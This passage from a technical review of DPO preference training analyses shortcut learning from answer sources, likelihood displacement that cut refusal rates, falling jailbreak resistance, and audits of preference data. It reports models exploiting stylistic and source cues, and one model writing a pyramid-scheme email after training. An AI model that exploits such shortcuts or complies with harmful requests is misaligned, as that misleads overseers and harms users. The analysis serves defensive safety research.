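| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

For three of the four models, using nine sources closed between a sixth and two fifths of the gap to the pooled data. Closing the whole gap was unlikely, because the label still depended entirely on the sources. Answers from the top-tier source models were always chosen, those from the bottom tier were always rejected, and only the three models in the middle appeared on both sides. A model could still have predicted every label by learning to rank the nine sources, although this is harder than learning to tell two sources apart.

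Much of the improvement came from IFEval, a test of instruction following. Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.1 points on it but lost about 3 on both GSM8K and a coding benchmark. IFEval was also one of the three benchmarks used to rank the sources. Curci and colleagues argue convincingly that no test questions leaked into the training data, but ranking the sources partly by how well they follow instructions may have made the chosen answers better at following instructions. That would raise the IFEval score whether or not diversity weakened a shortcut.

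### The case for fixed-source pairs

The recipe under attack comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The hypothesis is that some natural pairs improve a model when it trains on the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers, even though the chosen answers are no better than the model's own and imitating them hurts or at best doesn't help.

Their clearest demonstration uses a trivial skill, writing bold section headings. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers as chosen and two-heading answers as rejected raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. With the labels reversed, the model averaged 1.1 headings, and when both answers had three, it averaged 6.1. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that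 DPO can greatly exaggerate a formatting habit that happens to distinguish chosen from rejected answers.

At full scale, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, another open model from the Allen Institute. They paired answers from Qwen2.5-3B with answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and always labeled the larger model's answer as chosen. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which draws on much stronger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgments, gave 63.0. For OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the average was 55.0 with pairs labeled by model size and 54.8 with the official pooled data.

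These results conflict with those of Curci and colleagues, and no experiment isolates the reason. The two teams used different sources and trained different models. In the closest comparison, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model did well on fixed-source pairs and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model did badly, so the size of the trained model may matter. The length cue also differed. In the Qwen2.5 data, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), possibly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

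Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, in which a student classifier learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a weaker one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarities of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher to the ideal classifier, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Training helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 N > 0$$

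The first term is the useful signal from the difference between the teachers. $N$ measures how much that difference also points along the student's existing errors. With many dimensions and randomly chosen teachers, the errors barely overlap, so $N$ is close to zero and most pairs of teachers help. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

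Curci and colleagues object that real sources have systematic rather than random habits. The proof also uses a simplified loss without the sigmoid, so every pair keeps the same weight throughout training. Gradient starvation depends on those weights shrinking, so the theorem leaves out the process by which a source cue could crowd out quality.

Developers have still adopted the recipe. The Olmo 3 team combined fixed-source pairs with pooled ones, and Curci and colleagues think the results show that the two kinds complement each other.

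Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found further support in *Decomposing the Delta*, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. They kept a 3B model as the rejected source and used increasingly strong models as the chosen source. Scores in mathematics hardly changed, but scores in science and coding rose steadily. A judge model also found larger differences in reasoning quality. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chosen answers' advantage in how logically each step followed from the last grew from 0.96 to 2.08. So a wider gap between sources can provide more useful signal, even if it also makes the sources easier to recognize. The experiment compared only fixed-source datasets, so it can't show whether pooled pairs would have done better.

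Lee and colleagues then built single-source pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers could each be correct or incorrect. All four combinations raised the mathematics score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. The researchers conclude that most of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in the final answer. However, the score rose even when the chosen answers were incorrect and the rejected ones correct, so part of the gain may come from training on such text at all, whatever the labels.

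Taking the preferred answer from a better model does not always produce useful pairs. When Geng and colleagues paired preferred answers from Qwen2.5-72B with rejected answers from the 32B or 14B version, the trained model got worse. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on pairs from two search-trained models, with the 7B model's answers preferred over the 3B model's, lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions.

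Geng and colleagues also measured safety. On six tests where higher is safer, Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 93.2 before DPO. Its average fell to 87.3 after DPO on the official pooled data and to 85.5 on the Qwen2.5-3B over 1.5B pairs. It fell less on the other two fixed-source datasets, to 89.3 and 92.6. The model still refused plainly harmful requests about as often as before, and nearly all of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model past its refusals.

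They attribute the worst case to labeling by size, which favored the less safe source because Qwen2.5-3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B version. But training on the Llama-3.2 pair also lowered jailbreak resistance, from 90.1 to 82.0, even though the 3B version resists jailbreaks better than the 1B version. They suspect that models could learn little about safety from the prompts, which all four datasets shared. A source that is better on average isn't necessarily safer, and a label that depends only on the source cannot correct for this.

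### Does the source predict the label?

Wang and colleagues found that adding sources made models less safe. Attack success rates were generally lowest with single-source pairs, higher with pooled pairs and highest with fixed-source pairs. Curci and colleagues found that adding sources made models more capable. These findings are compatible if the effect depends on how well an answer's source predicts its label. When both answers come from the same source, the source can't predict the label. When one source supplies every preferred answer and another supplies every rejected one, the source predicts every label. When a judge chooses between answers from a larger pool, each source's answers are preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, so the source predicts the label less well. Adding a second source can therefore do harm, and adding many more undoes part of it.

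Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, come closest to testing this directly. They took answers from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to 60,000 prompts and labeled the same pairs in two ways. In one dataset, a reward model picked the chosen answer in each pair, and about 70% of the chosen answers came from Gemma. In the other, Gemma's answer was always the chosen one. They also built single-source datasets by sampling five answers from one model and pairing the best with the worst. Their main measure was the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat quality.

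| Training pairs | How often the source predicts the label | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Single-source, from the trained model | 50% | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Single-source, from Gemma | 50% | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Single-source, from Mistral | 50% | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model chooses | about 70% | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma always over Mistral | 100% | 13.3 | 10.3 |

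The order is nearly what the source explanation predicts, and the models trained on the fixed-source pairs picked up some of Gemma's stylistic habits. On a second chat benchmark, though, the fixed labels did slightly better than the reward model's for Llama-3.2-1B. The comparison is also confounded, because the fixed labels were worse by the reward model's standard as well as more predictable. They reversed the reward model's label wherever it scored Mistral's answer higher, and the chosen answer's average reward advantage was only half as large as with the reward model's labels.

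Geng and colleagues found evidence against this. They had GPT-4o relabel their Qwen2.5 pairs, and it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, so the source now predicted about four in five labels instead of all of them, while the answers stayed the same. The average score slipped from 63.4 to 62.9, when it should have risen if the source cue had been holding the model back. GPT-4o may have introduced a bias of its own, since the model trained on its labels wrote longer answers. Still, a perfectly predictive source did no visible harm to capability in this 8B model, which had already been through extensive SFT.

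## Why ranking the pairs correctly need not produce safe answers

A model can fit its preference pairs and still comply with harmful requests for reasons other than shortcut learning. It can learn to rank answers that it cannot write, or learn preferences that hold only for the exact wording in the training pairs. Training can also make both answers in a pair less probable, and the lost probability may go to harmful answers.

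### Ranking answers the model cannot write

In their 2025 paper on implicit rewards, Razin and colleagues proved that a model can learn to rank answers without learning to write the good ones. This counts against the explanation, which some researchers had suspected, that DPO's implicit reward ranks new answers poorly because the same model also has to learn to write good answers.

Let $\mathcal{C}(x)$ be the set of correct answers to prompt $x$. A reward function is a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, so it ranks every possible pair correctly. Theorem 1 states that the implicit reward of a model $\pi$ can be such a verifier even if, for every prompt,

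$$\pi(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x) \;\le\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x)\, e^{\delta/\beta}$$

The proof constructs a suitable model. One way is to multiply the reference probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, keep the probabilities of incorrect answers the same, and then scale all the probabilities down so that they add up to one. Every correct answer then leads every incorrect one by exactly $\delta$, and no answer's probability has grown by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, that factor is 2.7. A model that initially wrote a correct answer once in a million attempts could therefore rank every pair correctly and still write a correct answer less than three times in a million.

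Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on 1,000 networks of ten points each. The chosen answer was an ordering of the points that formed a cycle, and the rejected answer was one that did not. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked the correct ordering higher with an accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.980 for a separate reward model. They then had the model write one answer for each of the 1,200 networks, and it never wrote a correct cycle in any of three training runs with different random seeds.

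A random ordering of ten points traces a given cycle about once in 181,000 attempts, so a correct answer was very unlikely to appear by luck. The experiment's 3,600 attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of zero from one of, say, 1 in 10,000. But they clearly show that a model can rank pairs with 99% accuracy without being close to competent at writing correct answers.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound when the loss is close to zero. A tiny margin is enough to rank every pair correctly, but a loss of 0.007 needs a margin of $\delta = 5$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $e^{\delta/\beta}$ is then $e^{50}$, so the limit rules out nothing unless correct answers were astronomically rare to begin with.

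That condition may hold for hard puzzles, but it doesn't hold for refusals, because a refusal can be a single stock sentence, and most chat models already write one for many harmful requests. Conversely, suppose a model scored every safe answer at least $\delta$ above every unsafe one. Training would then have raised the probability of each safe answer, relative to any unsafe answer, by a factor of at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and the odds of writing a safe answer would have risen by at least the same factor. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of only 0.5 multiplies the odds by at least 148. A model that had refused 1% of the time would now refuse at least 60% of the time, and one that had refused 74% of the time would refuse more than 99%.

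The loss compares only two answers per prompt, and the model's preference for the safe one may not carry over to other answers it could write. If a model has near-zero loss but still complies with harmful requests it was trained on, its margins on the training pairs do not extend to all of those other answers.

### Dependence on exact wording

A developer can train a separate reward model on the same pairs as DPO, with the same loss and starting network, but the two methods compute the score differently. As a network processes a text, it builds a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that largely captures what the text means. A separate reward model has an extra layer, called a reward head, that computes the score as a weighted sum of these numbers for the complete answer. DPO computes its implicit reward from the probability of each token in the answer.

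If the hidden representations are held fixed, one training step on a pair moves the reward head's weights toward the representation of the chosen answer and away from that of the rejected one. Any other answer then gains reward if its representation is more like the chosen answer's and loses reward if it is more like the rejected answer's. A paraphrase of the chosen answer has a similar representation, so it gains reward too, even if the two share no words.

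In the simplest case for the implicit reward, each answer is a single token. The last layer of a language model holds one vector for every token in its vocabulary, and a token becomes more probable when its vector lines up with the hidden representation of the prompt. A training step on "Yes" over "No" changes only the vectors of those two tokens, so the model's ranking of "Sure" against "Never" stays the same. Razin and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the implicit reward's accuracy on tokens absent from the training data stays at 50% throughout training, even as the loss goes to zero. A reward head, however, can rank the same tokens correctly if the hidden representations are well organized.

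In longer answers, the effects of many tokens add up, and some have the wrong sign. Words that fit equally well at the same position compete for probability. For example, raising the probability of "Yes" can lower that of "Certainly", so a training step can reduce the implicit reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one.

Razin and colleagues showed this with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that had to agree or disagree with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers that agreed, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected answers that disagreed. Both kinds of reward ranked these perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward head was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. An accuracy so far below 50% means the preference had reversed. One reason may be that both paraphrased agreements began with "My", as did two of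 the four rejected training answers but none of the chosen ones.

That setup is extreme, with eight short answers and 50 passes through the data. For a more realistic test, the team trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the pooled chat dataset. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the test answers. The table shows average accuracy.

| Test pairs | Reward head | Implicit reward |
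|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, new prompts | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| The same pairs, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| The same pairs, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |

Both kinds of reward fitted the training pairs almost perfectly, with an average loss below 0.04 and an accuracy above 99.3%. But the implicit reward was only 64.6% accurate on new prompts from the same dataset. The labels here could not be inferred from a fixed source, so a low training loss can be a poor guide to accuracy on new pairs even with pooled data.

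The table supports the wording explanation less than its first four rows suggest. Paraphrasing lowered the reward head's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points and the implicit reward's by 6.7, and translation into French lowered the reward head's much more. The implicit reward was already less accurate before the wording changed. Razin and colleagues reply that new answers from the same dataset already express familiar ideas in different words, which would explain the low starting point. On code and mathematics, where the subject also changed, the implicit reward did as well as the reward head or better.

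A second experiment gives clearer evidence. The team trained on mathematics problems from RewardMATH and tested on those from RewardBench, whose answers have a different form. The reward head scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%, although both had scored about 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs. But on code, the implicit reward again did better, scoring 74.0% against the reward head's 60.4%.

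In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had measured a similar gap in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds of reward were about equally accurate. On other datasets, the separate reward model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. This partly conflicts with the later results on code and mathematics, which used different datasets. To check whether the gap affects what a model writes, Lin and colleagues gave Gemma-2B two further rounds of DPO on its own answers, using one of the two rewards to label them. The win rate on AlpacaEval reached 13.9% with the separate reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

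A learned preference can still carry over to small changes in wording. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a single pair also made lightly edited versions of the chosen answer more probable. The edits replaced a few words or changed the punctuation, so most tokens stayed the same, and the result is consistent with the failures on full paraphrases.

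For safety training, dependence on wording probably makes the source shortcut easier to learn, because an author's habits are largely habits of wording. It also suggests that a model can learn to favor GPT-4o's refusals without learning much about refusals in its own words. A model that reliably refused in GPT-4o's words would still be safe. But dependence on wording becomes dangerous when the model remains unlikely to use those words, or when training has also made its usual refusals less likely.

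### How both probabilities can fall

The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-probabilities and puts no limit on either one. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer from −40 to −60 and that of the rejected answer from −45 to −115. The gap has widened by 50, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the margin is 5 and the loss is 0.007. Yet the chosen answer is almost 500 million times less probable than before.

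Many researchers had seen chosen answers lose probability during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and asked where the lost probability goes. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

To find the cause, the researchers ran DPO on a single prompt that asked the model whether it would make a certain statement. Each answer was one token long. After brief SFT, they trained the model for 100 steps on one pair, such as "No" preferred over "Never".

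| Model | Trained to prefer | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |

In the last row, nearly all the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. Tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability only when the two tokens in the pair were similar.

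These figures give the largest fall between any two steps, and some of the effects didn't last. In the OLMo-1B runs on "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average by step 5, but by step 25 most of the probability was on "no" in lower case. In the Llama runs on "Sure" over "Yes", words such as "No" and "Maybe" were among the three that gained the most probability in some of the five runs at step 5, but in none at step 25, and by the end the probability of "Sure" had risen by 0.86 on average. The experiments show that DPO can move probability to the opposite answer while the loss falls, but not that a model usually favors that answer at the end of training.

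A model trained with DPO can rank a pair correctly and still give an unsafe answer because DPO moves the prompt's hidden representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the result may point in a very different direction from either.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token's vector has two entries, one for how strongly the token denies and one for how plain it is. Let "No" be (3, 1), "Never" (4, −1) and "Yes" (−3, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2), which means less denial and more plainness. A step in that direction changes each token's score in proportion to the dot product of its vector with (−1, 2), which is −1 for "No", −6 for "Never" and +5 for "Yes".

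If the three tokens start at 90%, 5% and 5%, half a step in this direction leaves "No" at 47%, "Never" at 0.2% and "Yes" at 53%. "No" has pulled further ahead of "Never", so the loss has fallen, but the model now gives the opposite answer more often than not. (The example leaves out changes to the token vectors themselves, which push "No" back up.)

Whole answers behave in a similar way, except that the hidden representations along the answer now matter as well. Let $h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ be the hidden representation after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of answer $y$, and let $|y|$ be the number of tokens in it. Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

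$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\; \sum_{k'=1}^{|y_l|} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}} \Big\|^2$$

The first term of the CHES score multiplies the summed representations of the two answers, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It is large when the answers are alike. The second term subtracts the same quantity computed between the chosen answer and itself. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen answer. The exact formula for that fall gives each pair of token positions its own coefficient. The CHES score sets all these coefficients to 1, and in real models they were mostly positive.

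To test the score, the team used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback and from AlpacaFarm, a set of human preferences. They trained models separately on five groups of 512 pairs, each from a different point in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always showed more displacement. Chosen answers lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor a comparison of only the final hidden representations predicted displacement.

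The score has a length bias. Almost all the products between hidden representations are positive, so a long rejected answer raises the score regardless of its content. For their safety experiments, Razin and colleagues used a version that corrects for the length of both answers.

Later work confirms the pattern but has not settled its cause. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a run in which the chosen answer's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected answer's falls throughout. Its analysis attributes the size of these changes to the starting probabilities and their direction to the similarity between the two answers' gradients. *Gradient-Gated DPO* distinguishes a decline in both answers' probabilities from two related patterns. In one, probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident in. In the other, training disproportionately suppresses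 answers that were already improbable. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven earlier papers that report displacement but describes the theory as partial.

### Refusal training that made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues then looked for catastrophic displacement in safety training. They started from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, and used prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. Each model generated both answers to every prompt it was trained on, so the pairs were single-source and on-policy. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked between them.

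For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After one pass through roughly 370 training pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the test prompts. In one example, Llama initially gave two nearly identical refusals to write an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training on prompts and pairs like these.

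The result is surprising because the data contained only safety pairs, so a trade-off with helpfulness does not explain it. To test whether the pairs of two refusals caused the drop in refusal rates, the team trained on those pairs alone, and the rates dropped as before. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals had the same effect.

The experiment compared plain DPO with three alternatives. One added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards imitation of the chosen answer. Another kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. The third used "gold" pairs, in which people had labeled answers from a varied set of models, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal.

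| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Much lower |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Higher than with the SFT term |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |

Filtering beat the SFT term even though the researchers had tuned that term's strength to maximize the refusal rate. The chosen answers became much less likely in the filtered runs and more likely in the runs with the SFT term, so a fall in their probability does not by itself make a model unsafe. The filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. The lost probability may have gone to other refusals, since each step pushed the model away from complying.

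The amount of training may also explain part of the benefit. Five percent of 370 pairs is about 18, which fits in a single batch of 32, so one pass is a single update, compared with about 12 for the full dataset. The comparison does not include a random 5% of the pairs, which would have been a useful control. The gold runs also used a learning rate five times lower than the others, which made their updates smaller for reasons unrelated to the data.

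Razin and colleagues don't claim that such failures are universal, and they note that displacement often seems harmless in ordinary chat training. Their safety result covers two models, one benchmark and the highest learning rate at which the loss still fell reliably. Within those limits, it shows that refusal rates can fall sharply during successful DPO training even when both responses in a pair come from the same source.

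### When the model's own refusals are the rejected answers

Displacement could instead explain poor safety after training on fixed-source pairs. In Wang and colleagues' fixed-source data, GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer and the model in training wrote every rejected one. Suppose the model already refuses 60% of the harmful prompts. Then 60% of the rejected answers are its own refusals, and if GPT-4o refuses those prompts too, most pairs compare two refusals. Training on these pairs lowers the probability of the model's own way of refusing.

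The other 40% of the pairs lower the probability of the model's compliant answers, so the net effect isn't obvious. It could be harmful for three reasons. First, more pairs penalize refusals than compliance. Second, refusals are short and similar, so making one less likely probably makes many others less likely too, while compliant answers differ from prompt to prompt. Third, GPT-4o's phrasing may start out so improbable for a small model that it remains rare even after a large increase in probability, in which case the model would lose its own refusals without acquiring GPT-4o's.

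If both answers begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel, so the model keeps its tendency to open with "I'm sorry, but I can't". The danger is therefore greater when the two sources refuse in different words.

This explanation is an inference from the results of Razin and colleagues and the way Wang and colleagues built their data, and neither team tested it. It also appears to conflict with one of Wang and colleagues' main findings, that single-source pairs generally gave the lowest attack success rates, because the pairs that damaged Llama and Gemma were single-source too. The two results are compatible if Wang and colleagues' single-source pairs contained fewer double refusals. That is plausible, because the best and worst of several answers are more likely to include one refusal and one compliant answer than two answers drawn at random are. Counting the refusals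 in both datasets would settle this.

The experiments by Geng and colleagues offer weak support. In their fixed-source pairs, both answers came from sources other than the model being trained, so no pair penalized that model's own refusals. Except on jailbreaks, the trained models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

A proper test would separate two things that the fixed-source data of Wang and colleagues combines.

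| Pairs | Does training punish the model's own refusals? | Does the source predict the label? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o over the model's own answer, all prompts | Yes | Always |
| GPT-4o over the model's own answer, only where the model complied | No | Always |
| GPT-4o over a third model's answer | Not directly | Always |
| One of the model's refusals over another | Yes | Never |

If displacement is the main cause, the attack success rate should fall sharply in the second row, and probably in the third unless the third model refuses in much the same words. If recognition of the source is the main cause, both rows should stay about as unsafe as the first. The last row is close to the experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which refusal rates dropped. For a fair comparison, each dataset needs the same number of pairs, the same starting model and, where possible, the same harmful prompts.

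Another check needs no new training data. Before training, the developer saves a set of the model's own refusals and compliant answers to harmful prompts, then measures the probability the model assigns to each answer before and after training. If displacement has occurred, the refusals should become less probable and the compliant answers more probable. If the model has learned only to recognize an answer's source, the two sets should change by about the same amount, since the model wrote both.

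### In what respect the pairs should differ

Displacement happens when the two answers in a pair are too similar, and shortcuts happen when they are too easy to tell apart. Making the answers more distinct in every respect could therefore reduce displacement but make shortcuts worse. For safety training, the answers should differ in whether they help with the harmful request and otherwise be as similar as possible.

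| | Similar style | Different style |
|---|---|---|
| **Same behavior** (two refusals) | Little to learn, and a high risk of displacement | Only style separates the answers, and the label may punish a good refusal |
| **Different behavior** (a refusal and a compliant answer) | Safety is the main difference | Safety separates the answers, but style may be learned first |

Most of the SORRY-Bench pairs belong in the top left cell, and those that remained after filtering are mostly in the bottom left. Fixed-source safety pairs belong in the right column, in either the top or bottom row depending on what the model in training wrote. A single measure of how much two answers differ overall does not distinguish the columns from the rows.

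The CHES score has the same limitation. It worked as a filter on SORRY-Bench partly because the same model wrote both answers in each pair, so they differed most in behavior. On fixed-source data, a filter for low scores might select the pairs that differ most in style. A developer would first need to label each answer as a refusal or not, then compare scores among pairs of the same kind.

Even in the bottom left cell, behavior and style are never fully separate. A refusal is usually shorter than a compliant answer and often opens with a stock phrase, so a model could learn to produce the phrase without judging the request. The gold pairs suggest that some difference in style is tolerable. Their answers came from many models, and the chosen answers gained probability with no drop in refusals. An answer's source may still have partly predicted whether it was chosen, since the pool included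 both safety-trained models and base models, and the safety-trained ones presumably wrote more of the refusals. But no single model's style was common to all the chosen answers, and every pair differed in behavior.

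## How to check preference pairs for shortcuts before training

A model can exploit only the cues in its training pairs, so a developer can look for shortcuts before training starts. The audits below range from a simple count to a search for cues nobody anticipated. Most measure how well something other than safety predicts which answer is chosen.

| Audit | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
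| Count by source | A record of who wrote each answer | How well the source alone predicts the label |
| Surface-feature classifier | Length, formatting and punctuation counts | How well style predicts the label, and which habits matter |
| Embedding classifier | A vector for each answer from an embedding model | The linear separability of chosen and rejected answers |
| Prompt-hidden classifier | A text classifier trained with and without the prompt | How much the label depends on the request |
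| Distance-calibrated reward margin | A reward model and the reference model's probabilities | A score for each pair |
| Feature search | Embeddings, a small extra network and a language model | A list of differences in plain language, with their effect on the label |

### Counting labels by source

The developer sorts the pairs into groups by their two sources and the kind of prompt, then counts how often each source supplied the chosen answer. Suppose group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $N$ pairs, and its more successful source wins a share $w_k$ of them. Someone who knows only the sources and the kind of prompt can then guess the label with accuracy

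$$\text{Acc}_{\text{source}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_k$$

The result is 100% for fixed-source pairs and 50% for single-source pairs. Small groups inflate the result. In a group of ten pairs labeled by coin toss, the source with more wins is preferred in 62% of pairs on average. It is safer to identify the winning sources on half of the prompts and measure accuracy on the other half.

For safety data, the most important split is between harmful and harmless requests. A cautious source may win most pairs on harmful requests and lose most on harmless ones, and an overall count would hide this.

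This kind of count exposed a shortcut in EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which people watch a video and choose the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,625 pairs of descriptions written by seven models. Every pair compared two different models, and the models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. A rule that always picked the description from the model with the higher win rate agreed with the human choice in 66% of pairs.

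The team then trained a logistic regression on 18 numbers that covered only the lengths of the two descriptions and which models wrote them. It scored 65.8 on weighted F1, a measure similar to accuracy on which random guessing gets about 50. Fine-tuned judges with 7 billion parameters scored 66.5 when given the descriptions and 66.8 when also given the video and sound. Length contributed little, since a regression that used only length scored 56.1. A regression that used only the model names scored 65.5, but fell to 47.3 when the researchers shuffled the names.

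The 7B judges were never given the model names, but they could have inferred them from the text, since a simple word-frequency classifier identified which model wrote a description 99.5% of the time. To test whether the judges favored the usual winners, Yang and colleagues selected the 552 pairs in which people had preferred the description from the model with the lower win rate. The trained judges still chose the usual winner's description in 63% to 80% of these pairs. Labeling mistakes may explain part of this, because only one person labeled each pair, and the selection included every pair in which that person chose the weaker model's description by mistake.

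A judge model with no training on these labels also picked the usual winner in 64% of the same pairs. So a language model may favor the same sources that people do, and a developer who uses one to label pooled pairs could build that preference into the data.

A source can also win often because it writes better answers. The count measures how predictable the labels are, not whether they are wrong, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that people chose answers for their style. The count also requires reliable records of which source wrote each answer, and it misses cues within a single source, such as a system prompt that the developer used only for the chosen answers.

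### Classifiers on surface features

To check for stylistic cues, the developer puts the two answers in each pair in random order and computes features of each, such as length, bold text, bullet points and exclamation marks. A logistic regression then predicts which answer is chosen from the differences in these features. Without the random order, the regression could score 100% by learning that the chosen answer always comes first. The accuracy on held-out pairs measures how well the cues together predict the choice, and the regression's weights suggest which cues contribute most.

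When the developer splits the data into folds for training and testing, all answers to a prompt should stay in the same fold. Otherwise, an answer that appears in several pairs can end up in both the training and the test data, so the classifier can use a memorized label instead of predicting it. Curci and colleagues followed this rule with their 11 formatting features.

Real datasets don't always have an obvious cue. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 169,000 comparisons. Chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Preference was almost uncorrelated with sentiment (0.017) or with polite phrases (−0.007).

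But weak cues can add up. Oprea and Bâra added four features to their reward models' text input: length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt. The best model's AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.84, while no single feature raised it above 0.80. They attribute the gain to interactions between the features. For an audit, the AUROC of the four features without the text would be more useful, because it would show how well a model could score without reading the answers.

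A list of features written in advance misses any habit that isn't on it. Huang and Goyal avoided this problem by calculating every token's average share of the text in chosen and in rejected answers, then ranking the tokens by the difference. In their pairs where Gemma's answer was always preferred to Mistral's, emoji and the asterisks that mark bold text and bullet points were much more common in the chosen answers. After DPO training on these pairs, five of the ten tokens whose use had grown most in Llama-2-7B's answers were emoji.

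The same method flagged the number of digits as a cue in mathematics. Huang and Goyal trained Llama-2-7B on GSM8K problems to prefer human solutions over its own, which contained fewer digits. After training, the model wrote more digits, often in repetitive and meaningless calculations, and its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%.

### Classifiers on embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector that captures much of its meaning. In this audit, a linear classifier predicts which answer was preferred from the difference between the two answers' vectors, and its held-out accuracy measures linear separability. The classifier can detect differences in tone, topic and content that a list of formatting features misses.

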